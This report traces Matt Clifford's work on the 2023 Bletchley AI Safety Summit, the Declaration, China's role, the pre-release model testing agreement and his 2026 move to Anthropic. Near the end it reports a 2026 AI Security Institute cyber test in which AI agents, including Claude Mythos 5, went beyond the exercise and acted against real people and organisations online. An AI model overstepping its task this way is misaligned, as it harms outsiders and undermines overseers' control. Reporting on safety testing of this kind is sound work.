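# Matt Clifford and the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit of November 2023

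## Clifford's job and what he said the summit achieved

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking base near London. It was the first major international summit on the risks of the most capable AI systems, and 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration there. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak appointed Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a diplomat, as representatives to prepare the summit. Such representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate a summit's agenda and texts with other governments before the leaders meet.

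Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps talented people find co-founders and invests in the companies they start. Since July 2022 he had also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. According to Harry Booth's TIME profile *Matt Clifford* (2024), he knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally and thought he could connect them with officials. He told Booth that governments had set ways of talking to each other, but "until last year they didn't have that for OpenAI and Anthropic".

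He first tried to fix this before the summit, in the spring of 2023, when he helped design a government taskforce on AI safety. It was modelled on Britain's Vaccine Taskforce and had an initial £100 million in funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, chaired it. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and at the time of the summit was turning into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

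### Why a summit that autumn

Sunak promised the summit in June 2023. The fullest account of the reasoning behind it is the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Commons hearing on 8 November, six days after the summit closed. Clifford began with the cost of training AI models. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, and training it was rumoured to have cost about $60 million. He expected OpenAI and others to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, or $600 million to $6 billion.

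More spending had so far produced more capable models, but neither governments nor developers could predict what a particular model would be able to do. By default, a company would release the finished model to almost anyone. On that reasoning, a government that waited for the 2024 models would learn of a dangerous ability at about the same time as the people who might abuse it. Clifford said the $60 million figure was only a rumour, but the argument depends much less on that figure than on the size of the jump and the fact that nobody could predict the result.

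In the ChinaTalk interview *Matt Clifford*, Clifford also gave Jordan Schneider a reason specific to Britain. He said Sunak believed there was a limited window in which to act, and that the UK was small and nimble enough to use it when other plausible AI powers could not.

The summit was about "frontier AI". In *What does the future of AI look like?*, a government web page from the week after the summit, Clifford defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. By this definition, a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one in 2026. Clifford gave the MPs a more practical test, under which a company counts as a frontier developer if it builds so close to the frontier that nobody knows during training what its system will be able to do. He saw the main dangers as misuse by people with bad intentions and systems that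 act against their users' intentions. When the committee's chair, Greg Clark, pressed him, he agreed that bias was also a safety risk.

On 4 September 2023 the UK government published five objectives for the summit:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action
- a process for further international collaboration on frontier AI safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
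- areas for joint research on safety, including the evaluation of models and new standards
- a showcase of how safe development would let people everywhere use AI for good

### Who did what

Ministers gave Clifford and Black the joint job of rallying "leading AI nations, companies and experts", according to the UK government's press release of 10 August 2023, *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*. The release did not divide the work between them. It described Clifford as one of very few people from the private sector ever to hold such a diplomatic post, and described the role as separate from his chairmanship of ARIA. Black had a more usual background, having been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and G20, deputy national security adviser and a senior Brexit negotiator, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*. In 2023 he was at Oxford University,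 on leave from the civil service.

The evidence that Black dealt with governments and Clifford with companies is weak. In September the government described both men as opening talks with countries and AI developers. Clifford travelled to Beijing with other members of the summit team and told the MPs that he had done "a lot of work with the Chinese Government". He thought he brought knowledge of the AI industry, which he called a narrow slice of what Britain discusses with any country or company.

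Credit for the summit as a whole is just as hard to assign. TIME wrote that Clifford "led negotiations" at the summit and did not mention Black. The August press release names Clifford first, but the September one names Black first. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, a profile of Sunak's adviser on AI, credits de Zoete with leading the UK's whole approach to AI, including the summit. TIME's phrase is fair only if it means that Clifford was one of two lead negotiators, not that he was in charge.

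Sunak made the larger political decisions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, credits him in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* with the "very big call" to invite China. Sunak also chaired the second day's closed session for G7 countries and other close partners, and announced the agreement on testing reached there. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, launched the formal consultation, hosted a roundtable with civil society groups and chaired the parallel session of ministers from all 28 countries.

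Officials in Donelan's department did much of the daily work. Contact with the White House and the US Department of Commerce was weekly at first and then daily. Clifford told the MPs that after ten weeks of this the department probably had the best qualified civil servants anywhere on the international side of AI, though he admitted to "a tiny bit of bias".

Hogarth's taskforce supplied the technical material. Its researchers presented early findings at the summit's roundtables, including a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to a user whose wording suggested a working-class background. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, acknowledged that much of this work had not yet been peer reviewed. Mian also said the government had come to know Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who would chair the summit's scientific report, through the taskforce's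 advisory board. Three leading AI companies had agreed to give the taskforce access to their models before Clifford started as sherpa. So two of the results Clifford later listed grew out of the taskforce, which he had helped to design but did not run.

Clifford told the MPs that he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier, which means the end of August, and that he would leave that Friday, 10 November.

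When Schneider asked what training he would have wanted beforehand, Clifford said he had needed to learn "different modes of influence". In a start-up, people have a reason to work toward the same goal because they own shares in the same company. Government has no such incentive, and he thought it should not have one. He said a crash course in how decisions get made, inside the British system and particularly outside it, would have helped him. He had started by asking what Britain wanted on AI and what it could offer in return. But the large technology companies were also dealing with the government over the Online Safety Bill, which several of them disliked, so a request about AI became part of that wider relationship. Requests to other countries were also part of wider relationships. Clifford agreed that he was "playing on easy mode" when Schneider suggested he had seen an unusually favourable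 part of the public sector, with new organisations, money and political cover.

### The verdict he gave MPs

At the hearing Clark asked what the summit had accomplished. Clifford ranked one result above the others: it had put AI safety on the international agenda. He conceded that the G7, the G20, the UN and the OECD had all taken up AI already, so his claim was about safety in particular. He also said that in the summer his team would probably have been happy with this as the main outcome. Four further results were, in his view, "at the upper end of what we hoped for":

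- the Bletchley Declaration, a first shared statement on what frontier AI is and what risks it carries, with both the United States and China among the signatories
- a "State of the Science" report under Bengio's chairmanship, for the next summit
- an agreement that nine AI companies would work with governments to test new models before release
- two more summits, in South Korea and then in France

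Clifford was assessing his own work, two days before he left the job, against hopes he had held privately. The published objectives are a better check. The Declaration and the later summits address the first two fairly directly, and the scientific report partly addresses the fourth. The testing agreement went further than the objectives, none of which mentioned governments examining models before release. Nothing on Clifford's list corresponds to the fifth objective, showcasing AI for good. The Institute for Government gave some outside support to the idea that the summit beat expectations, noting at the time that concrete announcements had not been guaranteed.

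Clifford described the summit's results more cautiously than the prime minister did. Sunak said the agreements showed "both the political will and the capability to control this technology", according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Clifford told MPs that the Declaration created no formal obligations and that the companies could in theory walk away from the testing agreement the next day. He also named three disputes that the summit had left open: whether developers should publish powerful models for anyone to use and alter, how far "safety" should extend to bias and unequal economic effects, and what place the global south would have when so few companies, all in the US, London or China, could afford to train the largest models.

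### What he said later

Clifford gave the most considered of his later judgments in the ChinaTalk interview, which took place before Meta released its Llama 3 model in April 2024. Schneider suggested that Bletchley had been the easy case, because getting countries to agree that a new technology matters is much simpler than getting them to accept limits on it. "I think that's fair," Clifford replied. He said the summit had one layer that was meant to be truly global, which he had always expected to be thin, and another among Western countries, which he called "quite thick and getting thicker". He described what the summit had secured in the global layer as small but important, and doubted that even this would have been possible half a year later, once China's AI industry had regained its confidence.

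Martin broadly supported the summit, but soon after it he wrote that both the Declaration and the companies' agreement were "relatively thin on detail". The two men agree about the global layer but disagree about the Western one, and which of them is right depends on what governments and companies later did with the testing agreement.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 recruited Clifford to write its plan for AI and the economy, and he then advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer. When he left that post in June 2025, for family reasons, he said that he had played "a small role" in making AI go well, according to Sifted's *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*. His public arguments had meanwhile moved towards economic growth. In *Going for Growth*, a Metacast podcast of 30 April 2026, he argued that Britain could become richer through widespread use of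 AI and more entrepreneurship.

### The move to Anthropic

On 2 September 2026 Anthropic, one of the nine companies in the testing agreement, announced that Clifford was joining it as managing director of international affairs, to lead its work with governments outside North America. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he said that no single actor should make the decisions that will shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took this seriously. He planned to remain chair of ARIA.

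Two days later Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the committee that questioned him in 2023, wrote to the minister for AI. Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called the double role "a clear conflict of interest" because ARIA spends public money on research that often involves AI. She asked what assessment preceded the decision, how the government would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict could be too serious for recusal to solve.

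Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA on 7 September, saying he did not want the new job to distract from the agency's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out; Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, observed that the same facts fit both versions. That day Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, sent ministers six questions, published as *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked the government to publish its assessment and to say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy roles and technology companies. Two days later, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing.

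The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah on ARIA for the government on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had judged in August that safeguards could manage the conflict. Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and ARIA would protect the information he had seen as chair. After the resignation, McDonald let Clifford remain until 6 November under tighter terms, which barred any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald also asked officials for ways to strengthen the department's handling of such conflicts. He did not set out the August assessment or answer Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal.

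Clifford's evidence to MPs, his explanation of the summit on the government's website and his interviews with ChinaTalk and TIME all predate his job at Anthropic. He gave the evidence almost three years before it. He was hardly neutral in 2023 either, since he invested in technology start-ups for a living. Critics raised this financial interest when he argued, well before 2026, that AI companies should be free to train their systems on copyrighted work. ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* quotes one of them, who found it "puzzling" that the man who had run the safety summit could go on to draft the government's AI strategy.

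## Agreeing the Declaration and bringing in China

Clifford and Black had to know which countries would attend before they could negotiate a common text, and the hardest case was China. Ministers decided early on to invite it. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the government thought an international conversation about AI governance would not be credible unless China was at least invited. He agreed, though he admitted that the idea was unpopular with some in Sunak's party.

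### The argument over the invitation

On 19 September 2023, James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, publicly argued for inviting China, saying Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in ...". Three weeks earlier, he had become the first foreign secretary to visit China in five years. Hughes (2023) noted in *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* that Sunak had earlier said the summit would be open to "like-minded" countries. When reporters asked whether China counted as one, Sunak's spokesman replied that it was an authoritarian country and "a significant challenge".

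The timing was bad because the public had learned a week earlier that police had arrested a Conservative parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. According to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*, some Conservative MPs wanted the government to formally classify China as a threat.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him in October asking him to cancel China's invitation. She argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control, and that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything it agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engagement made Britain look weak. Not all of the party's China hawks agreed. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, quoted Bob Seely,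 an MP who had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, calling the invitation "broadly good news", though he saw a risk that China would watch what others were doing and then go its own way.

The declaration imposes no obligations, so Truss's point about broken promises has limited force, because China has very little to break. But this also means that China gave up very little by signing.

### Beijing

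Clifford and Black both went to Beijing before the summit, according to DailyAI. Companies and officials wanted to talk, and Clifford said the visit was more like "pushing on an open door" than anyone on the team had expected, given how tense relations over technology had become.

Clifford was most struck by a presentation at the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute. Its staff went through autonomous replication (AI systems copying themselves without human help) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Clifford said the list was extremely similar to one he might have found on a Western online forum about AI risk, though he did not know how much of the similarity came from Western influence. Schneider was not surprised, and thought the Chinese discussion was largely derived from the Western one. Clifford took some comfort from that, since it meant the two sides had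 not developed separate vocabularies.

This is decent evidence that Chinese researchers and British officials could understand each other, but weaker evidence about the Chinese government's priorities, because the academy's researchers were presenting to foreign visitors who had come to discuss safety.

China's attendance was also uncertain. On 18 September China Daily published an editorial headlined *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation*. On 17 October the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit opened, said China had accepted the invitation but left itself room to withdraw at the last minute. Sunak said he could not be completely sure that China would come.

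China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that attended the summit, also lists attendees from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*. Clifford found it encouraging that China had been keen for its academics and companies to take part.

### Who was in which room

The organisers made agreement with China easier by keeping the most sensitive subject out of the sessions it attended. The design, which Clifford explained to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had three parts:

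| Session | Chair | China present? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November, all attendees | UK hosts | Yes | Bletchley Declaration |
| 2 November, ministers from all 28 countries | Michelle Donelan | Yes | Agreement to produce the "State of the Science" report |
| 2 November, like-minded countries and companies | Rishi Sunak | No | Agreement on testing before release |

From the outside this was hard to follow. A week before the summit, Forrest and Devlin had reported that Chinese officials would not be invited to the second day. On that day, Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, and Britain did not list China among the participants in Sunak's meeting. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been excluded, he did not answer directly. On 3 November the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had been there on the second day. Reuters' *China Took Part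 in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) relayed speculation that China had refused to back the testing agreement, and the ministry declined to say why China had not joined. One commentary, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), placed Wu in the closed-door leaders' meetings, but on Clifford's account he was in a different room.

Clifford told the MPs that "there was no disagreement". China had taken part fully in the ministers' track, and the organisers had always planned a separate session for like-minded countries. Evidence from before the dispute supports him, since Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said on the first day that China might not belong in some sessions. But the British government caused much of the confusion by declining to comment on individual countries' participation, even though its photographer had photographed Donelan meeting Wu at Bletchley that day.

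Clifford gave two reasons for the closed session. The first was trust, since the countries in it had shared values and a long history of security cooperation, and the testing they discussed was intrusive. The second was jurisdiction. He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western AI companies did not serve customers inside it, so the two groups were "in two separate universes". Aaron Bell, a Conservative member of the committee, pointed out that this could change, and it has. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI by September 2026. This makes the argument from jurisdiction much weaker, though the argument from trust still holds.

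Bell also asked what China's absence from the testing agreement meant for everyone else. Clifford, who stressed that he was no expert, answered that Chinese regulation was already much more stringent than anything in the West, partly because a state without free speech has to control its models tightly. A Chinese draft standard from October 2023, described by Concordia AI, illustrates this stringency. Testers would put 1,000 questions to a model, and at least 90% of its answers would have to pass. But the draft covered topics such as political content, discrimination and privacy, and Concordia AI noted that it did not focus on frontier safety. Such rules do not establish whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack, which was the sort of risk the British wanted to test for.

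### What the signatories agreed

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) adopts the definition of frontier AI that Clifford used, but also includes narrow AI systems, built for a specific purpose, whose abilities could cause comparable harm. Clifford said the definition had been contentious before the negotiations began.

The signatories name two main sources of danger: deliberate misuse of the models, and makers losing control of them because they do not behave as humans intend. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and add that frontier AI may amplify disinformation. Two weeks earlier, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) had reported that Sunak wanted the phrase "catastrophic harm". The agreed wording includes "catastrophic" but is milder, referring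 to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

A separate paragraph covers human rights, fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and accountability, and calls all of these issues "critically important".

The promises are mostly about process. The signatories will identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them. Each will develop its own policies according to risk, which they accept may differ with national circumstances and laws. They will support an international network of research on frontier safety, keep talking, and meet again in 2024. They say that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encourage these developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

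The Declaration does not limit what companies may build, set a capability level at which extra precautions would apply, or give governments a role in approving models. It creates no new institution and does not mention military AI or the open release of models. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some participants suggested turning voluntary commitments into law, requiring proof that some models were safe before deployment, and testing models early in their training. The chair recorded these as ideas for later summits.

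The Declaration is also not binding. Clifford described it to MPs as a communiqué and not a treaty.

Sources give the number of signatories as either 28 or 29 because the list of participants has 29 entries, one of which is the European Union. The UK government (2023) announced 28 countries and named the EU separately. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, wrote of "29 countries", which counts the EU as one. This is consistent with a note at the end of the Declaration that extends the word "countries" to international organisations. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, so there are now 29 countries and the EU.

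### Three disputes

When Clark asked where agreement had been hardest to reach, Clifford named the three disputes that the summit left open. He would not discuss the negotiations or say which country had objected to what.

Supporters of open release told the summit that publishing models in full makes powerful systems transparent and stops a few American companies from controlling them. Opponents called it "irreversible proliferation", since nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is out. Wu defended open release in his speech on the first day. Clifford later said that the two camps talk past each other because they have different threats in mind. Publishing software helps uncover hidden flaws, because more people look for them, but it does not stop a bad actor from using what the software can do. He also said of Meta that "open is a great strategy when you're behind", which could apply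 to China as well.

Governments disagreed on whether AI safety should cover bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects. Clifford thought it legitimate to look far beyond catastrophic risks, although the summit had concentrated on them. The negotiators dealt with the disagreement by including both kinds of harm in the Declaration without ranking them.

Countries without a company able to train the largest models, the takers in Clifford's classification, wanted to know what their place would be. Wu said that every nation had the right to develop and use AI, which Bill Drexel, a researcher at a Washington think tank, read as a reference to the American chip controls. So China, which Clifford classed as a maker, argued at Bletchley partly on behalf of the takers. The most concrete response at the summit was an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa, announced by Britain,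 Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others.

### Platitudes, and the people who were missing

The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* described the Declaration as "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". The Declaration's only commitment was to work together, and the article said it made no advance on the OECD's principles or on the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's 193 member states had adopted in 2021.

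Clifford defended the thin global layer by saying that the organisers had announced from the first day that it would be thin, and that it got China talking to the United States and Britain. He therefore conceded most of the criticism about commitments. The Lowy Institute goes too far in finding nothing new. The OECD and UNESCO texts both predate ChatGPT, and the United States was outside UNESCO in 2021. At Bletchley, the United States and China both endorsed the statement that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, including through loss of control.

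Clifford also exaggerated when he told MPs that the Declaration was signed by, "for the first time, the US and China". Both countries belong to the G20, which agreed AI principles in 2019, based on the OECD's. His claim holds for frontier AI but not for AI in general.

In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) called the meeting "a major diplomatic breakthrough" but acknowledged that it was far from solving every policy problem. Ciaran Martin, who also attended, argued that rules could not be truly global without China's signature, and that excluding it would not have slowed its AI development.

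Other critics objected to the guest list and the agenda. Taylor Wessing's *The AI safety summit* reported complaints that civil society and campaign groups were underrepresented. In *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, Margetts (2023) said that she was one of very few academics there and that the narrow focus on existential risk had lowered her expectations. She came away more positive because of the range of governments and companies present and the quality of the roundtables.

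Emran Mian told MPs that the press had "massively oversold" the split between campaigners worried about present harms and companies worried about extinction. He pointed to the published list of civil society guests and to events held beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute. Clifford mentioned the roundtable on bias and social harms, where the taskforce had shown its demonstration about social class. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, he said at a fringe event the day after the summit that the discussions had been about models due in 2024, not "killer robots".

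Clifford was largely right about timing. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) noted that OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, showed a "medium" risk of helping with weapons such as biological ones. The replies about the guest list are less convincing. An invitation to a preparatory event at the Royal Society was not an invitation to the summit at Bletchley, which had room for only about 150 people. The chair's summary also records participants asking for present harms to be treated with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, which suggests that some attendees shared the complaint.

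### Was the window narrow?

Clifford doubted that China would still have signed in May 2024, because he thought it had become more confident. In his account, China "felt very behind" in November 2023 because American export controls seemed to be working, but within months Huawei's chips were improving. He added that he might be too pessimistic. At the time of the summit, Drexel had similarly suggested that if China's leaders thought they could not keep up, they might favour strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down.

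The events of May 2024 were a fair test of Clifford's theory, and the results were mixed. China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement, as the theory would predict. However, American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva that month for government talks on AI.

Track-two talks, in which academics, companies and former officials meet alongside official diplomacy, depended less on this window of opportunity and had begun before the summit. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others convened the first International Dialogue for AI Safety at Ditchley Park in England. The participants went well beyond the Declaration, calling for compulsory registration of the most capable models, independent audits, and the shutdown of systems that crossed red lines. Clifford claimed only that Bletchley had "enabled and amplified" such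 talks. Singer, who organises track-two meetings, wrote that by October 2024 Chinese and Western scientists had issued further joint statements, with proposals for emergency preparedness and for ways to verify developers' safety tests. He also wrote that China's leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley, and that the Communist Party had by then linked AI safety to national security in a major policy document.

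Washington and Beijing agreed at a summit in May 2026 to revive official talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, so safety was not the only motive. Before the September meeting, Reuters reported in *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) that the United States wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. Cybersecurity was one of the two areas the Bletchley signatories had singled out, though this does not show that the Declaration led to the talks. Days after the meeting, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

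This counts against the broader version of Clifford's theory, that China would stop talking once it no longer felt behind. By 2026 the two countries were competing fiercely to build the best models, and Beijing was asking for more talks. Clifford's account also left out the American side. Roytburg reported the same week that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI while American officials quietly discussed them with China. Any agreement between the two countries depends at least as much on attitudes in Washington as on China's confidence in its chips.

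The most specific idea from the September talks was a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). It would go further than the Declaration by giving each government something definite to do when an incident happened. In September it was still a proposal, and American accusations that China had stolen AI technology were making it harder to agree on.

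## The agreement with AI companies on testing before release

On 2 November 2023, Sunak chaired a session, without China, on who should check new AI models for dangerous abilities before public release. Until then, AI companies had mostly done this themselves. Sunak and Clifford called the result a "landmark agreement".

### The case for government testing

Clifford used GPT-4 as an example to explain the problem to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. After finishing the model, OpenAI spent six months testing it, mostly with its own staff and a few outside contractors. Clifford thought this was responsible but saw two weaknesses. First, private companies do not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats to test for them, because governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Second, OpenAI could wait six months only because no other significant company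 then had a chatbot of this kind. By late 2023 it had rivals, and each month of testing delayed sales of the product.

Government testers can supply the missing knowledge, but they do much less to relieve competitive pressure, because their tests also take time. An agreement relieves that pressure only if all the serious competitors wait, and the Bletchley text sets no minimum period for testing.

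Katherine Fletcher, a committee member, worried that safety checks would cost so much that only big developers could survive. Clifford agreed that this would be "a huge risk" if small firms had to pay for them. He said this was why the summit had focused on the companies that build the largest models. A small business using a model from OpenAI or Google would have nothing to submit for testing.

### What the participants agreed

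The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session's conclusions, lists eleven participants on the government side: the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Clifford counted nine companies, but the statement has ten company names because it lists Google and Google DeepMind separately. Seven of the nine had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The British added Mistral, a French company that publishes its models, and Elon Musk's xAI, which Clifford called X.

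The participants agreed on the importance of working together to test the next generation of models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". This is broader than Clifford's summary, which mentioned only the most extreme risks. Most of the undertakings are on the government side. Governments would:

- see that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their own countries, both before and after deployment
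- invest in their own ability to test models, depending on their circumstances
- share results, where this is safe, with other countries where the model will be deployed
- work towards common testing methods and, in time, common standards

The companies accepted a responsibility to devise and run safety tests and to reduce the risks they find. But in the statement, no company explicitly promises to give a government access to a model, although Clifford told Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the committee, that she would find such a promise if she read it. Sunak (2023) came closest to describing one in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, when he welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models. The companies may well have agreed to this at the summit, but the published text does not bind them to it, even politically.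 The UK government was more careful in its press release, which announced agreement that governments have a role in seeing that external testing happens.

The wording about each government's own companies has mattered a great deal because eight of the nine companies were American. On a strict reading, the statement makes the US government responsible for ensuring that outsiders test those companies' models, and leaves Britain to cooperate and receive results. It also says that governments keep their responsibility to protect citizens from models deployed in their countries, so Britain did not depend wholly on American goodwill. But it gave Britain no right to test American models.

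Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement non-binding. Clifford had admitted to MPs that the companies could walk away, but he believed they had made it in good faith and hoped that anyone building close to the frontier would eventually join. According to Bracknell News, Sunak thought "binding requirements" would probably be necessary later but first wanted to move quickly without laws.

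### Access to the models

Britain already had a separate promise from three of the companies. In June 2023, Sunak announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He did not say this meant testing every model before release. A week later, The Next Web noted in *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. Five months after the speech, officials were still negotiating the details with all three. Clifford described the agreements as "very complex documents", because they had to protect commercial secrets, intellectual property and security.

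He gave MPs the general principle behind them. Governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public will get it:

- If people will use the model through a chatbot, the testers should be able to use it through a chatbot.
- If customers will be able to fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, the testers should be able to do that too. Most fine-tuning is harmless, but someone could use it to add dangerous knowledge.
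- If the company will publish the model for anyone to run and alter, the testers need the full model, including its weights, the numbers that make it up.

Britain was not asking the three companies for their weights, because they were not giving those to the public either.

Stephen Metcalfe, another member of the committee, worried that a government expert's questions during testing might reveal something about how to build a weapon, and that the model might learn from them. Clifford replied that ChatGPT did not learn from one session to the next. Britain's agreements also gave its testers "logging-free access", which meant the companies would not use the testers' inputs in any later version of a model.

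Clifford called testing models in the form released to the public a minimum. It is a fairly low one, because a criminal who steals the weights or gets around the safeguards has a more dangerous model than an ordinary customer does. By 2026 the AI Security Institute had gone further and was testing models with some of their safety filters disabled.

### Two institutes

In his June speech, Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the institute as "a new global hub" for testing. But on the first day of the summit, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that the United States would set up its own institute.

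Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) took this as evidence that the United States would not let Britain lead. Anand Menon, the head of a British think tank, told Bloomberg that the timing was "insensitive". A British official disagreed, saying that the Americans had shared their plans months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. Sunak publicly welcomed the new institute. The official's account makes it unlikely that the Americans ambushed Britain, but the two countries were still rivals, and Raimondo told the summit that "we will compete as nations".

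A second institute benefited Britain as long as the two institutes worked together. But it also meant that the American companies' own government could test their models, and might one day insist on doing so before Britain did.

### From slow start to routine

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the British institute test their newest models before release. The British and American institutes published the first detailed results in November 2024, from their joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December they published a similar study of OpenAI's o1.

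By the end of 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models, and testing before release had become normal for the leading American companies, though it remained voluntary. This is an achievement for an agreement with no legal force and no explicit promise of access. Clifford had expected the first government tests to cover the models of 2024, and they covered some of them.

### What the testers found in Mythos 5

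The institute's work on Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 shows what government testing can find and how it can go wrong. Anthropic had announced the model in June, so this was post-launch testing, which the Bletchley statement also covers.

The institute tested how well several models could carry out cyberattacks by setting them a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To see what the models were capable of, the testers gave them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. They ran the challenge 122 times.

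On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. In ten of the runs, AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps without supervision) had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

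Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its own model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. If the two organisations counted the same runs, Mythos 5 did this about one time in five, while all the other models together did it in one of 79 runs.

Afterwards, the institute stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic investigated why the model had behaved this way and published its findings in October, alongside an independent report.

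The testers were looking for hacking ability and found a model that exceeded its instructions, which was the other main danger Clifford had described to MPs in 2023. Anthropic might have found this by itself, but the public learned of it because a government body published what had happened. However, the institute's own set-up had let the models reach outsiders who never agreed to take part. Clifford's access rules protected the testers' secrets and the companies' property, but he did not mention protecting anyone else from the test.

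### The interruption of September 2026

A week after Clifford's appointment, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had, for the first time, left the institute out of its tests before release. The model was Anthropic's next, Mythos 5.1.

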